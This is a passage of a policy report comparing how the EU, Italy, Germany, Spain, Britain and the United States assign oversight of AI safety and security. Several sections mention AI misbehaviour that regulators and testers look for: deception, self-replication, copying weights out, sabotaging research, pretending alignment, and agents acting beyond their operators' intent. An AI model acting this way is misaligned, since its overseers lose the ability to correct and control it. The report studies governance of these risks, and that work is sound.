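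Most of the practical power lies with whoever writes those standards, because Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not list the attacks that a system must survive. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations and electrotechnical committees, are writing the details in a joint committee on AI. The Commission's 2023 request covered ten subjects and listed accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately. The committee then combined accuracy and robustness in one draft standard and gave cybersecurity its own. Different groups of technical experts now handle cybersecurity and the other two subjects, although Article 15 does not divide them between authorities.

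The standards are also late. The European Union gave this as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules in 2026, together with the slow appointment of national authorities. The omnibus changed these dates:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
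| At least one national "sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Article 15 therefore binds no provider yet. Systems sold before the new dates can mostly stay on sale without meeting the requirements unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. Governments have chosen the authorities for high-risk systems well before most of the work begins. National authorities can already enforce the Act's outright bans, which since 2 December 2026 have included the omnibus's additions on sexual imagery.

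### General-purpose models and the AI Office

A large language model does not fit this scheme well because it has no single intended purpose. The same model may be used in a homework helper and in a tool for writing malware. The Act therefore has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models". Only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it does so through its AI Office. A national market surveillance authority can inspect a hiring program built on such a model, but cannot enforce the duties of the company that trained the model.

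The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products and services that use the model.

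The definition lists safety and public security together, and it applies whether or not anyone intended the harm. The choice of regulator depends on how powerful the model is. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A small model that criminals have tuned for fraud would normally fall outside these rules, however much damage it did.

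Article 55 then sets duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk. It has to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It therefore has all four powers that make up ownership of a risk. Unlike the institute Britain set up in 2023, it can take a model off the market.

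The 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's supervision from models to many of the systems built on them. It now has exclusive competence when the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system. It also supervises AI in the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU's Digital Services Act covers. The AI Office therefore supervises a company's chatbot built on its own model, while a hiring tool that an unrelated firm builds on that model remains under the national authority.

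National authorities also keep supervising several kinds of AI system even when one company makes both the model and the system: AI in products under Annex I, safety components of critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems of police, border authorities and banks. A surgical robot running on its maker's own language model would stay with the medical-device authority. The exceptions follow existing sectors and apply to both accidents and attacks.

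The AI Office gained the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff, seal offices during an inspection and order a company to give access to its AI system. They can impose fines, and can charge companies that refuse to cooperate daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a national authority suspects an infringement by a company the office supervises, it can ask the office to act. The office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines.

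### Four risks in one code

The Act leaves the meaning of "assess and reduce" open, as it does with Article 15. For general-purpose models, a Code of Practice fills the gap. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter for models with systemic risk is called "Safety and Security". Companies that sign it must always examine four risks:

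- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it easier to carry out attacks, or to cause accidents, with such materials.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. The code mentions deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- **Cyber offence.** The model helps with large, sophisticated attacks on computers, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
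- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion or deception.

Cyber offence and deliberate manipulation are misuse, but loss of control is not, so sorting these risks by intent would split the list. The chemical and biological category covers "attacks or accidents", so the same assessment covers a terrorist's weapon and a researcher's mistake.

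The code uses "safety" and "security" for different safeguards. Safety mitigations change what the model does or what users can get from it, for example by filtering its training data or teaching it to refuse requests. Security mitigations protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. This is close to the British usage of 2023, in which misuse came under safety. The two overlap, though. Safety mitigations have to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks. The security objectives cover insider threats, including the model itself, which might copy its own weights to an outside computer or sabotage the company's work. Computer-security measures designed against disloyal employees therefore also help defend against loss of control.

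Incident reporting also combines safety and security, with every report going to the AI Office. A signatory has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Early drafts of the code also required every signatory to examine the risk of large-scale discrimination. Later drafts took it off the compulsory list, which annoyed civil society groups. The final version still requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but gives them more freedom to decide which ones count. The compulsory risks mainly have in common the severe, large-scale damage that the drafters feared, whether from accidents or attacks.

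The code is voluntary and has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they give no presumption of conformity. It also removes the Commission's power to approve them by a binding act. A provider can still demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A provider that refuses to sign must show by other means that it meets Article 55. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

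### What the Act leaves to each country

Article 70 requires every member state to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. One market surveillance authority must act as the single point of contact. The article does not specify what type of body to name, but it requires staff who together understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety. Few existing agencies have that combination of expertise.

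Article 74 sets out who supervises AI in some sectors. Product inspectors normally also supervise the AI in the products they inspect, although a country may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. Financial supervisors normally supervise the AI that banks use in their regulated services. For AI in law enforcement (including biometric systems), migration, justice and elections, countries must choose a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Article 74 also gives market surveillance authorities the right to see a provider's documentation and training data, and in limited cases its source code.

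That leaves many other uses of AI, including in hiring, education and access to public services. A country can assign their oversight to almost any competent and independent regulator.

### Italy's cybersecurity agency

In Italy, Law 132 of September 2025 gave the remaining market surveillance to the Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale (ACN), which is also the single point of contact. Italy founded ACN in 2021 under the prime minister's authority to protect the country's networks. AgID, the agency that digitises Italy's public administration, promotes AI and acts as the notifying authority. The Bank of Italy, the stock market regulator Consob and the insurance supervisor remain responsible for their own sectors.

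The law assigns supervision to ACN "anche" ("also") for the purpose of protecting cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is therefore one reason for the choice, but ACN's mandate covers AI systems in general. Its inspectors will have to judge whether a hiring program discriminates against women as well as whether a hacker could alter its rankings.

The government also wanted ACN to promote AI as a resource for national cybersecurity, under a separate article of the bill listed in an Italian Senate committee document. ACN therefore encourages one use of AI and supervises the others. Combining these roles may give the agency better engineers, but it also gives it a stake in the technology's success, and the AI Act requires supervisors to be impartial.

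Critics have focused on independence. In March 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told parliament and the government that it already had the independence and expertise the job required. The Commission later reminded Italy of the special conditions for policing, migration and justice. Law 132 names no separate market surveillance authority for those uses, though it leaves the Garante's existing powers intact. Because ACN answers to the prime minister, it may be a poor judge of the government's own police software, even if it knows a great deal about attacks.

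ACN's designation has been in force since October 2025, but the law left the agency's detailed powers to a later decree. Federica Meta (2026), in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti*, reported that on 10 June 2026 the cabinet approved the draft decrees, which give AgID and ACN the central roles. The draft on the authorities would give both agencies the Act's powers to supervise, inspect and punish. The government had sent this text to parliament as draft 421, according to the opinion that the Garante Privacy (2026) delivered on 29 July.

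### Germany's network regulator and its cybersecurity office

Germany published the law naming its authorities in the federal gazette on 28 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline of August 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur, which already checked radio equipment on the market, is the market surveillance authority wherever the law doesn't name another. The exceptions are extensive. Existing product authorities remain responsible for their products, the financial regulator BaFin oversees the companies it supervises, and the Länder oversee their own public bodies.

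The Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), the federal cybersecurity office, has a supporting role. The law assigns this role to whichever authority Germany names under the Cyber Resilience Act, and to the BSI until Germany names one. If the BSI suspects that a high-risk system violates the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, it informs the responsible market surveillance authority, which decides whether to act and reports the result back to the BSI. For most sectors, the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur also jointly write the test specifications for these requirements.

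The BSI thus owns part of the risk, because it has information and a say in the tests, but this law doesn't let it order a company to fix an AI system. It supported the arrangement in its *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), telling parliament that cybersecurity was the foundation of trustworthy AI and that cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur was the core of the bill. It also welcomed its new role as the notifying authority for biometric systems, where it already had expertise. The BSI used the argument about foundations to support a law that put another body in charge, though Italy could have used the same argument to defend its choice of ACN.

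The objections in Germany were mostly about the number of authorities. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) records that the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products too. The Bundesrat asked to delete the clause that left this task with the sector authorities, even though many of them belong to the Länder. The final law kept the clause. The industry association Bitkom, in *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), warned that the EU's rules were being applied in a complex structure with widely distributed responsibilities.

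Parliament's answer included a central complaints office at the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards each case to the right authority so that citizens don't have to work out which one is responsible for the risk. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats supported the bill in committee, the far-right AfD and the Greens opposed it, and the Left abstained. The committee added a review of the whole structure within 18 months and a resolution that Germany should continue to aim for a "one-stop shop".

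Germany addressed the problem of independence by creating a three-member chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur to oversee AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. The regulator's president chairs it, the vice-presidents are the other members, and none of them may take instructions. In 2024, Germany's data protection authorities had asked to be given this work. Three senior officials of a government regulator may still be unable to ignore outside pressure, but the law forbids that pressure, and Italy's law has no such ban for ACN's AI work.

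### Spain's AI agency

Spain's parliament provided for the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and a royal decree approved its statute in August 2023. The agency's purposes include reducing significant risks to people's *seguridad* (here meaning safety), health and fundamental rights. It belongs to the digital ministry.

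A draft law that the Spanish government approved in March 2025 would make AESIA the main market surveillance authority. It would assign oversight of several sensitive uses to other bodies, including justice to the council that governs the judiciary and elections to the electoral board. AESIA's existence therefore has a firmer legal basis than its enforcement powers under the Act, which the draft was meant to settle. The objection about independence also applies here, because the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI chairs the agency.

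The table shows where three AI systems would go. The Spanish column follows the draft law.

| AI system | Italy | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company's hiring program | ACN | Bundesnetzagentur | AESIA |
| Bank's credit-scoring program | Bank of Italy | BaFin | Bank of Spain |
| National police's facial recognition | ACN, under the 2025 law | Independent chamber in the Bundesnetzagentur | Data protection agency |

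In all three countries, a financial supervisor oversees the bank's program because Article 74 assigns it that role. The hiring program falls to a different kind of body in each country because the Act gives little direction on who should oversee it. A definition selects the regulator when the law ties it to an existing authority, and otherwise governments mostly use the institutions they already have. Italy had a young cybersecurity agency close to the prime minister, Germany had a regulator with experience of checking products, and Spain had an AI agency with no law to enforce yet. Italian, German and Spanish each have one everyday word for both safety and security, so vocabulary can't explain why only Italy put its cybersecurity agency in charge.

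## Changing an institute's name and remit: the United Kingdom

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's science and technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain kept the same authority and changed the word, unlike EU countries, where different authorities apply the same legal definitions. The institute stayed in the same department with the same legal position, so its work before and after gives some evidence of how a name affects what an institution does. The effect of the name is hard to isolate, though, because Kyle also gave the institute new instructions and the AI systems it studied were improving all the time.

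### The remit of November 2023

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which UK ministers announced in April 2023 and funded with £100 million. They made it permanent that November and gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. They also wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

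Social harms were prominent in these plans. The institute would check models for biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy, and its researchers might build tools to find bias in training data. Disinformation came mainly under misuse, because testers would measure whether a model could help someone run a large disinformation campaign. For dangers to the country, the institute would draw on defence and national security specialists.

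All this was a plan for what early evaluations would "likely" cover, so it doesn't show how much bias testing the staff did before 2025.

### The announcement of February 2025

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presented control of AI's risks as a condition for economic growth.

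Ten days later he explained the change to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His reasons were that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months and that the public expected such a body to deal with these dangers. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his own department would handle.

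He also gave the institute more to do. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. Its scientists would continue working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to study whether AI models could help with science that has both peaceful and hostile uses.

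The government's 2023 definitions had treated a criminal's use of a chatbot as a matter of safety, not "AI security". Kyle used "security" differently, to include weapons, fraud and cyberattacks. This gave much of the institute's work a new label without moving it to another body.

The renaming has confused outside observers. The institute had covered both safety and security since 2023, when ministers already wanted it to test whether models could help cybercriminals. Yet the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its database of national AI policies, describes the renaming as broadening the mandate to cover both. The new criminal misuse team did add work on crime, but the decision on bias narrowed the remit.

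### What ended, grew and continued

At the time of the announcement, Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". The table compares the 2023 plans with the institute's later activities.

| Line of work | Plan in 2023 | After February 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Evaluations, tools to examine training data | Left to the department | Ended as a focus |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Evaluations of effects on people and democracy | "Human influence" research, large experiments | Continued |
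| Crime | Part of the misuse tests | Separate team with the Home Office | Grew |
| Biological and chemical dangers | Part of the misuse tests | "Dual-use science" research | Continued |
| Safeguards against misuse | Attacks on safeguards, research on better ones | A research area and a Red Team sub-team | Continued |
| Loss of control | Evaluations of deception and self-copying | Research on alignment, control and autonomy, and grants | Grew |

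Kyle's statement was therefore right about most of the institute's subjects but wrong about bias. Freedom of speech was not among the 2023 priorities, so excluding it did not end any planned work.

Misinformation is a less clear case. Assured (2025), a trade publication, reported experts' concern that the institute would no longer address bias or misinformation. However, Kyle's letter to Onwurah did not mention misinformation, and the AI Security Institute later published a study in the journal *Science* of how AI models persuade people. Measuring a model's persuasiveness covers much of what the government had said about manipulation in 2023, although it differs from tracking false stories in an election.

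The criminal misuse team is the clearest addition. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes AI that already supports cybercrime, impersonation scams and the manipulation of victims. It also advertises for staff to study how criminals might become faster and harder to detect. According to techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade association, the institute also opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 for research on preventing misuse.

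The AI Security Institute kept working on loss of control after its change of name, although no human intends that risk and the word "security" might suggest a focus on deliberate harm. Kyle ended his letter by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. In May 2025 the institute published a research agenda that included autonomous systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. It later listed alignment (making systems behave as intended), control (overseeing them even if they are somewhat misaligned) and autonomy as separate research areas.

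When the agenda appeared, the institute's alignment team explained that its researchers take a promising proposal for making AI systems safe and sketch a safety case for it, which is a structured argument that a system built this way would not cause serious harm. Sketching the case reveals steps that nobody can yet justify. The team then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, so that specialists can work on it without first becoming experts on AI risk. The AI Security Institute said the work was needed because no known technical safeguard would be reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

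Staff also look for misalignment in existing models. A 2026 job advertisement, *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, describes one sub-team that stress-tests safeguards against misuse and another that works on loss of control. The second looks for models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, sabotage research, or try to copy themselves out of their developers' computers. It tests models before and after release, and shares its findings with companies and the British and allied governments.

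Funding moved in the same direction. In the summer of 2025 the institute and other funders opened the Alignment Project. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists a budget of over £15 million and grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The call for proposals, in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, describes the old problem of losing control of AI in the new language of security. Applicants can work on preventing AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even if the systems try to, or on designing systems that don't try. Loss of control thus remained part of the institute's work after the name change because officials could describe it as a threat to security, which would have been harder to do with a biased hiring program.

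The overall budget is harder to compare. In 2023 the government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, if the need remained. Its November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million, but this also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share can't be worked out from the total.

### Critics and the government's answers

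Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the change soon after Kyle announced it. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in such systems and extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating these problems but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation that was insulated from industry partnerships and met the standards of safety-critical engineering.

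Her reading of the defence partnership goes further than Kyle's letter. In the letter, the laboratory helps to assess what models can do in science, and nothing suggests that the institute would approve products for the armed forces. The government had also ruled out certificates in 2023, when it wrote that the institute would not designate any system as "safe". That statement formally answers part of the objection, but a ministry could still treat a test report with only mild criticism as approval.

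Khlaaf's point about industry is stronger. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced both the new name and an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth. The government was thus partnering with a company while its institute tested that company's models. Ministers have since stressed independence, telling parliament in October 2026 that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. But the institute still needs those companies' permission to test their models before release.

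Kyle replied that his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and through work on AI assurance (independent checks on AI systems). This division of labour was reasonable in February 2025, but it became less convincing in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department.

### Who does what since July 2026

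Burnham's reorganisation moved the institute to the Cabinet Office without changing its name again. The UK government gave responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector to the same department. The rest of the science ministry's work went elsewhere:

| Body | Responsibility | Means of acting |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office | Testing frontier models, research, proposals for standards | Agreements with companies |
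| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Security of computer systems, including AI | Guidance, technical advice, help during attacks |
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, AI in the civil service | Policy and coordination |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | Online safety, misinformation and disinformation | Policy, oversight of the media regulator Ofcom |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AI adoption and new technologies in the economy | Policy and support for business |

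The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the national technical authority for cybersecurity. It has issued guidelines for building AI systems securely, and the UK government followed them with a voluntary code of practice for protecting AI from hacking and sabotage. The government defined "AI security" in 2023 as this kind of protection. The institute, which adopted the word "security" later, has a different job from the NCSC because it concentrates on what models can do and how they behave. Their work overlaps where a model can find software flaws or a user defeats a model's safeguards.

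When the government described the reorganisation, it said where work on misinformation would move but did not mention AI bias. Victims of discrimination can still use equality and data protection law, and the regulators for those fields still exist. But it became unclear who in government should study biased AI, the job that Kyle had taken away from the institute.

In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) thought that spreading AI policy so widely might leave nobody able to grasp it. He wrote that it wasn't clear how much of it the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee from day to day. Burnham has since added more coordination at the top. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to Burnham, who also announced on 30 November a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

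The institute is now very close to the prime minister. Jade Leung was his AI adviser while also serving as the institute's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that in September 2026 she moved to two new posts, as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce. This closeness helps the testers' findings quickly reach the prime minister, who can act on them, but it also makes it harder for the institute to appear independent if it has to criticise a government policy.

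### An institute without statutory powers

The institute still has no statutory powers. It is part of a government department, and no Act of Parliament defines its duties. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that giving it a right to see companies' models would require legislation.

In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the report in parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month *Politico* reported that the White House had asked American AI companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

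Ministers had to negotiate to get that result. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), written statement HCWS357 of 12 October, describes talks with the companies and the US government, first at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and then at the United Nations in New York. Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute's security title, its defence links and its place beside the prime minister may have helped in these talks, but none gave it a right of access to the models.

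### The measures of 12 October 2026

The same statement contained three measures that bear on the division of responsibility. They followed a summer in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had acted beyond what their operators intended. In September, Narayan had told parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all reported such incidents.

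The first measure used AI as a tool for cyber defence, which is security work in the ordinary sense. In two pilot programmes, the Government Cyber Unit had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories of program code belonging to 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme, starting with the weaknesses in the highest-risk systems.

The second was a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. The government wants to be able to establish what went wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. The NCSC, DCMS and the institute are all working on the plan, and each has part of the necessary expertise. For example, the NCSC knows how to contain an intruder in a network, and the institute knows how agents misbehave. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers warned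 that an incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. They had not yet decided who would be in charge during such an incident.

The third could change the law through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The bill sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It also brings data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT under those rules, requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raises the fines. Narayan said the government was considering changes so that operators would better understand and protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". One idea is to identify and report near misses, which a duty to report serious attacks would not cover.

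If ministers go ahead, loss of control will enter British law through a cybersecurity statute, even though academics classify it as a safety problem. The choice of law would determine who has to act. The bill regulates hospitals, utilities and their suppliers, so a water company might have to guard against an AI agent acting outside its instructions, while the developer that trained the agent would have no new duty unless it also ran a regulated service. The EU put its main duties for this risk on the developer. Narayan promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to implement them.

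### The letter to the prime minister and the case for a regulator

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks, mainly loss of control. It was published the next day at Burnham's request. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that existing safety techniques had serious limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

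They concluded that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. The letter is still good evidence that the 2025 renaming did not confine the institute to threats from criminals and hostile states, because the institute's most prominent advice to a prime minister so far has concerned a danger that can arise without an attacker.

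Burnham's response in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) combined safety and security. He called for an international "Manchester Compact" under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check developers' work. He also discussed a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which he thought AI tools had probably enabled. The government will amend the bill to commit to reviewing whether the new rules should cover public services. The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

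These proposals move the institute closer to setting rules, but companies can still ignore them. Burnham asked AI developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. In October, Taylor (2026) had already described the institute in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew.

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by Ritchie, argues that the promise was sensible but was based on AI abilities that were then hypothetical and now exist. Ritchie cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which uncovered thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The government has avoided a commitment. In a September letter to a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) said only that it was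 keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Narayan (2026) came closer to making a case for regulation in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the speech that accompanied the October measures. Narayan recalled that Britain's early child labour laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them until parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors, in 1833. The institute, by contrast, has more than 100 technical specialists but no law for them to enforce.

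The case for making the institute the enforcer is that it has the expertise, and a new regulator would have to compete with it for scarce staff. But companies cooperate partly because the institute's findings carry no penalty. If its testers could also block a release, developers would have a reason to show them as little as the law allowed. One solution is to give the legal powers to another body and keep the institute as its technical adviser, much as Germany's cybersecurity office advises the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

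Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the institute expand by supporting a British industry of independent AI testers. It would maintain Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, and help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet those requirements. They say even this would exceed the institute's remit as a security research body and need a deliberate political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

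A legal right to test models would end the dependence on goodwill, but it would not solve the problem that arose in September. Most of the companies are American. If Washington again asked them to keep a model from British testers, and British law required them to hand it over, they would have to defy one government or keep the model out of Britain.

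## Orders that move authority between agencies: the United States

American officials have renamed their AI institute twice. Between the renamings, they made a larger change to who handles AI risk, without changing the institute's mandate. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, a binding instruction to federal agencies, that put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding how good at hacking a model must be to qualify for early government review. The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. NIST, the standards agency that hosts the institute, has only an advisory role in the new process.

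### Three names and two mandates

The institute's first mandate followed an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The first of the order's eight principles was that AI "must be safe and secure". Two days later the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, announced the AI Safety Institute. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute to Lead Efforts on AI Safety*, the institute would evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for their safety, security and testing, and work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also lists reducing discrimination by algorithms and supporting AI that preserves privacy.

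The department published a strategy for the institute in May 2024. The American National Standards Institute's notice *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes a mission that included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. "Safety" therefore had roughly the same broad sense as in Britain's founding paper. NIST based the strategy on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

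The institute was working on national security well before it was first renamed. In November 2024 it set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Institutes of Health. They planned joint tests of what AI models could contribute to nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, and to conventional military power. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

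On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the center six tasks. By late November 2026 the center had a new name, and its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed the same six tasks.

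| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models; authentication of AI-generated content | Guidelines on the security of AI systems; voluntary standards with industry | Same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Tests of models | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Unclassified tests for national security risks, under voluntary agreements | Same |
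| Rival countries | Stopping adversaries from misusing American AI | Comparing US and adversary systems; tracking the adoption of foreign AI | Same |
| Hidden flaws in foreign systems | Not a separate subject in the announcements | Looking for backdoors, covert behaviour and foreign influence | Same |
| Discrimination and privacy | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Other US agencies | Chairing TRAINS | Joint tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Same |
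| Foreign governments | Working with similar institutes, such as Britain's | Guarding against "burdensome" regulation of US technology; ensuring US dominance of standards | Same |

The word "safety" does not appear in the six tasks of 2025, while "security" appears in several. Britain put "security" in its institute's name, while the United States put it in the mandate and used "standards" and "innovation" in the name. Both governments dropped discrimination as a subject of their institutes' work within four months of each other.

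Under the new mandate, the institute is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but the word "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can already show, which makes loss of control harder to include. The mandate mentions covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems only in the task about adversaries' products. If an American model deceived its operators, staff could still study the deception as a capability that may threaten national security, but they would have to make that argument themselves.

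Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would stay secure by "our national security standards". He evidently objected to regulation, and he kept national security as the reason for testing.

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness, and wrote that in AI governance "language is never neutral". *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The mandates partly support both views. Tests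 for weapons risks, voluntary agreements with companies and the TRAINS taskforce all survived, but the new mandate dropped individual rights and gave an institute that had been building an international network the job of resisting foreign regulation.

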